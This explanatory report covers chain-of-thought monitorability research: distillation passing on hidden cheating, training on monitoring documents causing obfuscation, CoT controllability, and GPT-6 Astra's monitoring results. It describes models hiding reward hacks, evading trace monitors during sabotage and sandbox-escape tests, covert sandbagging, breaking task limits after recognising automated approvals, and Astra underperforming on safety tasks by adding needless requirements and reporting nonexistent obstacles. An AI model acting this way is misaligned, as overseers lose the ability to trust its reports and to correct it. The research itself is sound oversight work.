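*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared two models built from the same base model, one distilled on a small number of examples and the other trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled model used far more human-sounding words and logical connectors, and it more often tried several approaches and reflected on its own reasoning. This may make its reasoning easier to read, but a connector such as "therefore" doesn't show that the model used one step to reach the next.

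*ReJump* (2025) represents a trace as a tree of partial solutions and records how the model jumps between them. By this measure, distilled models resembled their teachers more than their own base models in most cases. Compared with the base models, they tried more solutions, got a smaller share of them right, and reached the right final answer more often. If a base model makes one attempt with a 50% chance of success, and a distilled model makes three independent attempts with a 40% chance each, the distilled model has a 78% chance of finding at least one correct solution. In such a case, the copied habit of trying alternatives improves the odds of success, and a monitor can see it in the text.

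*ReJump* also compared a distilled 32-billion-parameter model with QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning. QwQ explored more, checked more, and did more unnecessary reasoning. The researchers call the comparison preliminary because the two models' training data and duration may have differed greatly. The comparison did not measure which model was more faithful.

Distillation can also give a student methods that reinforcement learning would be unlikely to produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The distilled version scored above the base model whatever the number of attempts. According to the paper, reinforcement learning does not take a model beyond what its base model can already do, while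 distillation adds new patterns of reasoning from the teacher. If the same is true of concealment, a student that would almost never hide anything by itself could learn to do so from a teacher's traces.

### Inheriting a predecessor's habits

Redwood Research raised the concern that later Anthropic models could partly inherit obfuscated thinking if Anthropic starts their training with reasoning from the models whose graders could read their traces. Ryan Greenblatt also thinks it plausible that this starting data contains examples in which a model clearly did some reasoning without writing it down, and that this habit carries over to many other tasks. Even after a developer fixes its graders, later models could still inherit these problems from the earlier models' reasoning.

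Such a head start could make hidden hacks dominant much sooner. In the earlier numerical example, they started at 1% of attempts and overtook honest work after about 5.8 units of training. If inherited habits raised their starting share to 10% at the expense of open hacks, hidden hacks would overtake honest work after only about 2.6 units.

How developers select traces can add to the problem. Developers often sample many attempts, keep those with correct answers, and fine-tune on them. Suppose a model makes 500 honest attempts, of which 150 pass the tests, and 100 hacks, all of which pass. All but ten of the hacks mention what the model is doing.

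| Traces kept | Honest | Open hacks | Hidden hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that pass the tests | 150 | 90 | 10 |
| Those that also pass a monitor of the trace | 150 | 0 | 10 |

The monitor reduces the share of examples with cheating from 40% to about 6%, which should make the next model cheat less. But in every remaining example of cheating, the reasoning conceals it. A check on the code itself could remove hacks whether or not the reasoning mentions them.

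Redwood presents inheritance as a possibility and reports no test of it. *ReJump* found that students took on their teachers' patterns of reasoning, which gives the idea some indirect support, but it did not examine concealment. A direct test would need a teacher known to hide its misbehaviour, such as the Qwen checkpoint from Anwar and colleagues that hid nearly all of its hacks. Researchers could first train one model on this teacher's traces and another on the traces of a similar model that cheats openly, then give both the same reinforcement learning and compare their g-mean² scores.

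### Model-generated data and control over the trace

In a November 2026 study of how different training stages affect monitorability, OpenAI found that model-generated data can increase CoT controllability, a model's ability to change its chain of thought as instructed. A model with more control may be better at keeping incriminating statements out of its chain of thought if it has a reason to.

One possible explanation is that the earlier model often adapts its reasoning to instructions, and a student trained on its traces learns to do the same. Controllability would then be another habit that passes between generations of models, but the finding doesn't establish this mechanism.

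OpenAI describes controllability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, because a model that can control its reasoning traces won't necessarily use that ability to deceive a monitor. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's finding therefore supports treating model-generated data as a risk, but doesn't show how much harder such data has made any particular model to monitor.

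### Training data that discusses monitoring

A model can also learn about monitoring from ordinary text. Its pretraining data may include researchers' published papers and discussions about reading models' traces. The model might learn from these that someone is reading its reasoning and what they are looking for, even though no example shows it how to hide anything.

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested this with synthetic documents in *Training on documents about monitoring leads to CoT obfuscation* (2026). They first fine-tuned models on documents that taught a bad behaviour, such as concealing known product defects from customers. They then trained one copy of each model on more documents about the behaviour, and another copy, which they call monitor-aware, on documents about a monitor that reads traces for signs of the behaviour and has offending models shut down. Both copies were trained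 on the same total number of documents, none of which contained example traces.

Undetected deception increased in all eight models they tested. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Measure | More behaviour documents | Monitor-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with detected deception | 44.7% | 12.0% |
| Responses with undetected deception | 1.7% | 25.7% |
| Share of deception detected | 96% | 32% |
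| Deceptive responses when the model can't reason first | 10.5% | 16.6% |

If the monitor-aware copy had stopped using its trace to plan the deception, it should have deceived about as often as it did without reasoning, which was 16.6% of the time (last row). Instead it deceived more than twice as often, which suggests that the trace still helped it deceive. A separate model judged that 93.8% of the first copy's traces could only have come from a case with a defect, compared with 38.4% of the monitor-aware copy's. The monitor-aware copy's traces often discussed in general terms what information to share with the customer, without mentioning the defect.

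Anwar and colleagues reproduced the effect in the same model. Their version denied the defect in 55.6% of cases that had one, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. The original model almost never denied a defect, so it gives no baseline for how many denials a monitor would normally catch. Haskins and colleagues' comparison between two deceptive copies is better evidence that the documents about monitoring caused the concealment.

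The effect was smaller when the misbehaviour needed more reasoning. In another task, the model had to construct a complete command to steal login credentials. Detection fell by 7.4% on the turns where GPT-OSS-120B carried out the theft and by 22.5% on the other turns, where it did not need to mention its plan. When the model knew about the monitor, it mainly left out statements it did not need, much as models did in the MATS experiments when their outputs were penalised.

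Training a model on documents about monitoring also changed how it responded to later reinforcement learning. Haskins and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on programming problems with a loophole in the tests and penalised it when a monitor found reasoning about the loophole. Copies that had been trained on the documents learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than the controls, although both started at similar rates. If a model already knows about the monitor, penalising flagged reasoning may therefore teach it to hide its cheating sooner.

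Models with more control over their traces tended to evade the monitor better, with a correlation of 0.80 across the eight models. This seems to conflict with the tests Inc. Russia describes. However, the sample is small, and Haskins and colleagues gave the models a behaviour to hide and warned them about being caught. Control may matter less in tests where a model has no such reason to use it.

A reader of the study suggested a more innocent explanation. The product-defect task included an instruction not to reveal internal information to outsiders. After reading that a monitor could see its trace, the model might have applied this instruction to the trace too. The monitor loses the same evidence in either case, but if this explanation is right, a developer might restore much of that evidence by clearly allowing the model to discuss internal information in its trace.

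Haskins and colleagues say their documents gave the models much more concentrated exposure to monitoring than real pretraining would, and that their monitor was probably simpler than the best ones in use. They say their results show that such concealment can arise, but not that current models are likely to have learned it. They suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of pretraining data or reducing models' control over their traces. To test how much the first would help, researchers could mix different amounts of such documents into an ordinary pretraining corpus and find the amount at which concealment begins.

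## Control over the reasoning text, and reasoning without it

A model can keep a plan out of its chain of thought if it has enough control over what it writes there, or if it can carry out the plan without writing anything. Ordinary training can strengthen both abilities even if no reward depends on the chain of thought. Researchers measure them separately, as CoT controllability and no-CoT capability.

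### The CoT-Control tests

In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities released CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks that test whether models can change their reasoning on request. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a bug in real software, with one instruction about the reasoning trace. A model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, add a given word to every sentence, or answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

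Ideally, researchers would test whether models with harmful goals of their own can hide those goals from a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* calls the instructions a practical proxy, because researchers can't easily recreate every reason a model might have to evade a monitor.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the 13 models in the study followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time, although the same models followed instructions about their final output 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. They often failed even when they had understood the instruction. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR" (a logical operation), used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

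News reports gave two top scores. The Decoder gives a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek's R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives a maximum of about 15.4% for 13 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI says that no "current frontier model" scored above 15.4%, which probably explains the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and the study also tested two of its successors. The highest score overall is therefore probably 36.1%, and 15.4% is probably the highest among models that were still current.

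Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points. Prompts found by automated search increased control on the instructions used in the search but helped little with new ones, such as leaving out the spaces between words. Stronger models often mentioned the instruction in their traces even when told not to, which a monitor would easily notice.

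In two families of open models, larger models had more control, though the gains tapered off at larger sizes. Control fell when models reasoned for longer or worked on harder tasks. It also fell during reinforcement learning. The control score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open 7-billion-parameter model, dropped by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

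Longer traces fail more often partly because of how they are scored. If one slip makes a trace fail, and a model follows the instruction in a share p of its sentences, a trace of n sentences passes with probability pⁿ, assuming slips are independent. At p = 0.95, a trace of 20 sentences passes 36% of the time and a trace of 100 sentences passes 0.6% of the time.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. But the researchers did not know why it was so low or whether it would stay low, and they had not tried to raise it by training. OpenAI began reporting the score in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled traces of 10,000 characters 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

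### The rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, the scores had risen sharply. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The last column comes from applying the simple model above in reverse, assuming 50 sentences per trace.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction | Implied slips per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
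| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.0 |

By this estimate, the rate of slips roughly halved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and fell by almost three quarters from Sol to Astra. The underlying skill may have improved more steadily than the scores. Some instructions are easier to follow than others, so slips are probably not independent and the column is only a rough guide. The score for the whole trace matters more for monitoring, because one revealing sentence may be enough to expose a plan.

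Comparing traces of similar length prevents a model from scoring higher just because it reasons more briefly. It also means that these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier series. An English trace of 10,000 characters is roughly 2,500 tokens long, so GPT-5.4 Thinking had to follow its instruction for at least twice as long as the models in the table.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace. Six months earlier, OpenAI had described low controllability as reassuring.

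### Why reinforcement learning had opposite effects

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, whereas the March study found a steep fall in OLMo. Tomek Korbak and Micah Carroll worked on both studies, so different definitions of control probably don't explain the contrast. The findings are compatible as stated, but they leave open which effect a developer should expect. The March result describes one small model's training, and OpenAI claimed in November only that an increase is possible.

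Model size explains little by itself. Larger open models had more control in March, but GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is almost certainly far larger than OLMo, scored only 0.2%. Size might matter indirectly if a larger model can follow an instruction while solving a problem. Reinforcement learning could then teach it to do both, while a small model would have to neglect one.

The type of training task is a more likely explanation. OLMo's training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, so the model gained nothing from being able to reason in lowercase or avoid a word. If reinforcement learning narrows a model's reasoning to a few regular patterns, as Xiong and colleagues suggested, those patterns may be hard to change on request. Commercial models are also trained on tasks that reward following a user's instructions in the answer. The same parameters produce both the answer and the reasoning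 trace, so instruction-following could spread to the trace, as the effects of penalties on the output did in the MATS team's experiments.

Training data may also contribute. The OLMo model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as "RL-Zero" in its name indicates. Commercial developers often fine-tune a model on an earlier model's reasoning before reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that model-generated data can also increase control. Some of the rise between GPT-5.5 and Astra may have come from such data. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the choice of data affected monitorability, and it may well affect control too.

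A model's score could fall without any loss of skill if its traces became longer, and reinforcement learning on mathematics often lengthens traces. For a model that follows the instruction in 95% of its sentences, going from 20 sentences to 66 lowers the pass rate from 36% to 3.4%, a tenfold drop. Length can't explain much of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Astra, because their scores come from traces of similar length.

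Another possibility is that newer models have more control because they rely less on their traces. Changing the words in a trace interferes with the reasoning if the model uses them to work out an answer, but a model that can reach the answer in its activations can write almost anything in its trace. The lower scores on harder tasks in March fit this explanation. If it is correct, better pretraining could raise control even if reinforcement learning stayed the same.

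OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning traces is a less likely cause, because it affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, which still had very little control over its reasoning text, and did not affect GPT-5.5.

The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. To test them, researchers could train copies of one model on mathematics alone, on instruction following alone, and on both. They could then compare the copies on traces of equal length, with separate scores for problems the model can and can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

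### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI's November study found that the ability to reason without a chain of thought depends on different parts of development. Base models (models that have only been pretrained) with lower perplexity reason better without one, and some architecture changes also help.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text that it hasn't seen in training. For a text of N tokens, let p_i be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next at position i:

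log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i, summed over i = 1 to N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to the three tokens of a text. Its log-perplexity is about 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives values measured on the company's internal code. The last two columns below are calculated from these values, assuming the logarithms are natural. The typical probability is a geometric mean.

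| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

During pretraining, a model predicts each token without first writing out any reasoning. Suppose the text reads "17 × 24 =" and continues with the answer. The model has to predict 408 without writing out the steps, so it must either do the multiplication in its activations or remember the result. Published text is full of such gaps. A mathematician writes "it follows that" and skips four lines of algebra, or a programmer writes a constant without explaining how they calculated it. A model that fills these gaps better has lower perplexity,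 so pretraining directly rewards unwritten reasoning.

This also explains a limitation that Pachocki mentions. Letting a model write out a chain of thought greatly improves what it can do but doesn't lower its perplexity, because perplexity measures only how well the model predicts existing text.

A compilation by draganover, published on LessWrong in December 2026, collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the fine-tuned model can do without a written reasoning trace. In it, draganover argues that lower perplexity reliably leads to more unwritten reasoning and therefore makes models harder to monitor. However, a model can also lower its perplexity by learning more facts or imitating an author's style more closely, so how much of a drop in perplexity comes from better reasoning has to be tested separately.

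The correlation is weaker evidence of causation than that wording suggests, because newer base models tend to have lower perplexity but also receive different later training. That training may improve no-CoT capability too, as it did in Yu and colleagues' small model. A stronger test would give identical later training to base models with different perplexities. OpenAI's model-family experiment came close to this. Its larger models, which had much more pretraining, were harder to monitor than smaller models of equal ability.

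The history of OpenAI's models is also consistent with this. According to thezvi, pretraining went through a long flat period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and began improving again with GPT-5.3. The two training runs in which OpenAI found stable monitorability, those of o3 and GPT-5.1, both fall within that period. Their results show how reinforcement learning affected monitorability while pretraining was barely improving, and are much weaker evidence about its effect on a stronger base model.

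The shape of this curve is uncertain. Philosopher Toby Ord worries that it may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. thezvi doubts that this explains the curve but considers it possible. He adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

Architecture affects no-CoT capability by changing how many dependent steps fit between one token and the next. A model with 100 layers that needs ten for each step can do ten steps before it produces the next token. Better pretraining might teach it to do a step in five layers, which would double the number of steps. A developer can also add layers or run the same layers more than once, which draganover notes GPT-6 Astra reportedly does. The two kinds of improvement multiply, so doubling the depth and halving the layers needed for each step could allow 40 steps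 instead of ten.

Pachocki expects that models in the 0.68–0.70 range will further weaken the main current methods of checking whether models are aligned. He also warns that perplexity has a floor, whose level is unknown because nobody knows how predictable the text is. As models approach that floor, smaller drops in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. A steady fall in perplexity could then hide an accelerating loss of monitorability.

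### How much models can do without writing

Researchers often express no-CoT capability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts without written reasoning. They measure a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. draganover wants all leading developers to publish how this horizon relates to the perplexity of their base models, as OpenAI has done.

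Researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks with no reasoning tokens and compared it with GPT-5.5. Astra did at least as well on 33 of them, and its accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher on average, though the gains were very uneven.

| Test without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Strategic scheming (open-ended) | 36% | 85% |
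| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra also followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% on that benchmark. Astra did poorly on crosswords and sudoku, which suggests that some kinds of search still depend on writing down intermediate attempts.

Converting these results into one time horizon proved difficult. The researchers fitted a curve to the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

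chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

H is the time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t = H, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the short-answer benchmarks, Astra's horizon was 2.5 hours and k was about 0.28. Because k is so small, the curve is nearly flat. Tasks would have to be more than 20,000 times as long for the chance of success to fall from 80% to 20%, so small changes in the data greatly change the estimated horizon.

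The benchmarks contained too few long tasks to show where Astra starts to fail, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had almost fully solved gave 9 minutes. Their overall guess was 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with a range from under a minute to about an hour.

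A reader objected to the imaginary failures because assuming that Astra would always fail new tasks that take people two to four hours could make the horizon much too short. The real results suggest that Astra might well succeed on about half of them. The reader concluded only that the horizon is probably longer than 8 minutes. The comparison of accuracy on identical tests is better evidence that no-CoT capability has grown, since it doesn't depend on imaginary tasks.

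Text can also help a model reason even when the text doesn't describe the reasoning. When the same researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, still allowing no reasoning tokens, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. Each extra token gives the model another place to do computation in its activations, whatever the token is. The effect was small on most other benchmarks they tried. Extra tokens also don't remove the architectural limit on dependent steps, because the computation they add runs in parallel. But a long, harmless trace could still support some reasoning that a monitor never sees.

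### Why neither ability measures monitorability

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. Most of the changes requested in controllability tests wouldn't stop a monitor from understanding the trace. A plan to cheat is just as clear in lowercase, and a model can explain every step of its reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". OpenAI also points out that models can control some features of their traces better than others, so a narrow set of instructions may give a score that is too high or too low.

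A model that can barely control its reasoning text may still leave out important information. R1 had the lowest controllability of the 13 models, at 0.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently had the highest. Yet in Anthropic's study, R1 mentioned troubling hints less than half as often as Claude did, even though it wasn't told to leave them out. Across all hints, R1 mentioned them more often than Claude, so the ranking depends on which hints are counted, but neither result follows from the models' controllability.

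Greater control over its reasoning text doesn't always help a model evade monitoring. Mixed results from Inc. Russia and Haskins and colleagues suggest that this control matters most when the model has a reason to use it.

Models that can use a clue without writing about it often write about it anyway. METR's detector still worked on clues this simple because the models usually wrote something about them. No-CoT capability shows where a model could act without revealing its reasoning, but how often it does so depends on its tendencies, which training can change without making the model more capable.

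A model's control over its reasoning text and its ability to reason without that text are more worrying together. A model that can do a task in its activations may still describe what it is doing out of habit, but if it can also control its reasoning text, it could leave that description out when it has a reason to. A model that needs the text to do the task would have to disguise the steps as it writes them, which is much harder. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text.

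A time horizon may also understate what an agent can plan over a long job. One reader of the estimates for Astra argued that even four minutes of unwritten planning is enough for an agent to consider escaping and look for harmless-seeming ways to investigate how, and that the agent can repeat such planning any number of times. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies are competent. But this reader also found the trend extremely concerning, because longer horizons and better planning might soon make oversight effectively impossible.

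## Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models

OpenAI's tests on the training runs behind o3 and GPT-5.1 found that average monitorability was stable. But in the GPT-6 Astra system card, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability, using GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, as the main comparison.

OpenAI first tested the two models under ordinary conditions, in which researchers do nothing to influence what a model reveals, to measure how much information a monitor normally gets. It also tested them under adversarial conditions, in which researchers push a model to evade monitoring, to measure how much it could hide.

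### Ordinary conditions

OpenAI ran both models through its monitorability suite and three newer tests at several levels of reasoning effort. It used Sol as the monitor in every test and gave it the task plus either the trace, the actions and final output, or all three.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's g-mean² compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces |
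| Actions and final output only | Consistently higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Monitors that could read the trace still did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so Astra's trace remains useful. Sol may also be better at interpreting its own style of reasoning than Astra's, which would exaggerate the gap.

Astra's trace-only score fell mostly because it more often wrote very little or nothing before acting. Suppose a monitor catches 30% of bad runs with short traces and 80% of those with long ones, whichever model wrote them. If 20% of Sol's traces and 60% of Astra's are short, the monitor catches 70% of Sol's bad runs and 50% of Astra's. Comparing only traces of equal length would show no difference between the models, even though the monitor misses more of Astra's bad runs overall. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra's traces were much shorter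 than Sol's, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

Comparing traces of equal length shows where something else has changed:

| Test | Trace-only result at equal length |
|---|---|
| Health questions with missing evidence | Astra no worse at short lengths, once empty traces are left out |
| SHADE-Arena (secret side tasks) | Small gap at short lengths, largely gone at longer ones |
| Impossible coding tasks | Astra worse at short lengths but not at longer ones |
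| Health questions with a patient's opinion | Astra worse even at longer lengths |
| Destructive actions | Astra worse even at longer lengths |

In the last two tests, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its trace gave what looked like an independent reason for them. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as routine code restructuring. OpenAI says this wording isn't necessarily deliberate obfuscation. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* describes Astra as more likely to "intentionally conceal" its reasoning, but these ordinary tests don't support a claim that strong.

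Some of the improvement in the action-only score is real. Astra's final answers acknowledged a patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, although Astra's traces revealed less about the opinion's influence.

Astra's higher scores than Sol on some other tests are weak evidence that it is easier to monitor. In SHADE-Arena, Astra and Sol smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. On a test of whether models ask for confirmation before acting, Sol's lower score at medium effort came mostly from two missed cases.

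### Adversarial conditions

For the adversarial tests, OpenAI gave the models secret tasks or told them to underperform, then removed those instructions from what the monitor saw.

| Test | Monitor that reads only the trace | Monitor that also sees actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging OpenAI services during a coding job | Astra evades it far more often than Sol, especially at low effort and with step-by-step guidance | A specialised monitor misses almost nothing |
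| Escaping a sandbox (a restricted computing environment) | Astra evades it mainly at low effort | No successful evasion |
| Attacking a decoy server | Catches every attack unless Astra knows about the monitor, then substantially fewer | Catches every attack |
| Deliberately failing exam questions | Catches under 11% when Astra is told to evade it, compared with nearly 100% for Sol | OpenAI's general monitor catches almost none from either model |

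The decoy-server result is the most worrying of the trace-only results because Astra revealed less in its trace once it learned that a monitor was reading it, even though OpenAI had not told it to hide anything. However, OpenAI had told Astra to attack the server, which it seldom did unprompted. On the exam questions, merely mentioning the monitor made no clear difference.

Astra's actions usually revealed sabotage and escape attempts. Detecting them this way offers less protection in practice than the table suggests, because someone has to respond to the alert. OpenAI's production monitor assigns each problem a priority and pages the security team only for the highest one. Astra sometimes avoided triggering that priority during sabotage.

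Seeing a model's actions helps a monitor much less against sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. On questions about dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to. OpenAI's general monitor missed almost all of this even when the models had no instruction to hide it, so that weakness predates Astra. However, a specialised monitor that reads the trace could catch Sol but not Astra. On a set of 50 programming tasks, the specialised monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging when Astra tried to evade it, and the general monitor caught 2.1%. OpenAI concludes that it would "likely be unable to catch it reliably" if Astra tried to sandbag covertly.

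Astra could also lower its score on a monitorability test when told to be less monitorable, but it could not raise its score when asked. The ability to lower it is enough to make test results misleading, because a model could reason normally during tests and reveal less elsewhere.

### Tasks that require written steps

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it had to write down. The researchers gave it a software task and a secret math problem, and it had to put the problem's answer in its code without alerting the monitor. They chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve.

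Astra solved these problems, but a monitor with access to everything always detected the mathematics. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't yet do complex reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. Sol failed some of the problems almost every time they were side tasks, although it usually solved them when they were its only task.

This is good evidence for tasks in which the necessary steps are suspicious. The monitor was looking for mathematics, which has no place in an unrelated programming job. But a harmful task may require a chain of thought in which every written step would look normal for the job. For example, an agent that intends to leak a file might write out a list of the company's servers and their backup times, and do only the last step, choosing where to send the file, in its activations.

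The sandbox test suggests that longer reasoning still helps the monitor. Astra evaded the trace-only monitor less often at higher reasoning effort, apparently because it had more chances to accidentally mention the side task.

### The UK AI Security Institute's assessment

The institute tested Astra before its release and estimated its time horizon for competition mathematics without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because the problems or their solutions may have been in its training data, which would let it recall answers instead of working them out.

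Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole increase. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could also do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning. The independent estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, based on 37 benchmarks, is similar too, though well-known benchmarks could also be contaminated.

The institute made three other observations that affect monitoring:

- Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, though its control was much weaker over longer stretches.
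- Its traces were more compressed than those of Sol or GPT-5.5 and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, some of which a reader with the right context could probably understand.
- OpenAI's interface did not consistently provide summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Outsiders who see only summaries would have little to monitor.

In its assessment, the institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitors, but it did not test whether Astra actually evades them and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. The Stack nevertheless presents the assessment as confirming the monitoring problems OpenAI described.

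Another test by the institute shows that the trace can still be informative. The institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where attacking outside software projects was out of bounds. In runs chosen because such attacks were likely, Astra considered the limits of its task in every trace but often broke them. It sometimes asked for permission, recognised in its trace that the reply was automated, and proceeded anyway. A monitor that saw only the actions could not have detected that Astra had recognised this.

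### Underperformance without instructions to hide it

OpenAI later found a case in which Astra underperformed without anyone telling it to. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra added unnecessary requirements to safety work, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

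The researchers then gave Astra coding tasks that differed mainly in their stated purpose. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the stated purpose was safety research and about 16% when it was making AI more capable. Sol did not show this effect. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

This doesn't establish that Astra was pursuing a hidden plan. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggests that it judged the safety tasks suspicious but avoided refusing them outright, which would explain the effect of the warning. Traces sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt, which gave some indication that the work would suffer. But the traces usually didn't include the reason for the poor work, and OpenAI found the pattern by comparing results on matched tasks.

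The loss of monitorability also makes it harder to assess how well Astra behaves. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% fewer times for Astra. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's cases and raised no false alarms, Sol misbehaved about 81 times. Astra could have misbehaved just as often if the monitor caught only 42% of its cases. Such a large drop in the catch rate seems unlikely for the examples OpenAI published, such as bypassing access controls, because the actions themselves are visible. For subtler misbehaviour, fewer flags are much weaker evidence of better alignment.

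### GPT-6.2 Astra and the quality of the monitor

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, reports that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that saw both the chain of thought and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests.

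OpenAI wrote in September that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to it.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the monitor in the UK AI Security Institute's test, reported by Exame. It missed 51% of violations when it had access to GPT-6 Astra's full trace, compared with 19% when it did not. An ideal monitor could not do worse with more information, because it could ignore the trace and judge only the actions. The additional misses therefore came from how this monitor used the trace, perhaps because it accepted GPT-6 Astra's justifications.

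The miss rates don't establish that monitorability fell, because g-mean² also depends on false alarms:

| Hypothetical false alarms | g-mean² with actions only | g-mean² with the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of good runs in both cases | 0.81 × 0.95 = 0.77 | 0.49 × 0.95 = 0.47 |
| 40% with actions only, 1% with the trace | 0.81 × 0.60 = 0.49 | 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.49 |

If the false alarm rate did not change, seeing the trace made the monitor much worse at telling good runs from bad ones. But if the trace also prevented many false alarms, the monitor may only have become more reluctant to flag runs.

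A developer can protect against this problem by running two monitors, one without access to the trace, and investigating any run that either one flags. In the institute's test, this combination would have missed at most 19% of violations, though it would have raised at least as many false alarms as either monitor alone. A more capable monitor is not a reliable substitute. GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than Sol, yet Sol benefited from reading Astra's trace in OpenAI's suite. The two results come from different tests, so they can't show which model is the better monitor.

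### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to Astra's greater intelligence. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said at the launch that the company did not believe that direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning trace or a change in architecture had caused the decline. According to the system card, Astra's greater control over its trace correlates with its greater ability to work without one.

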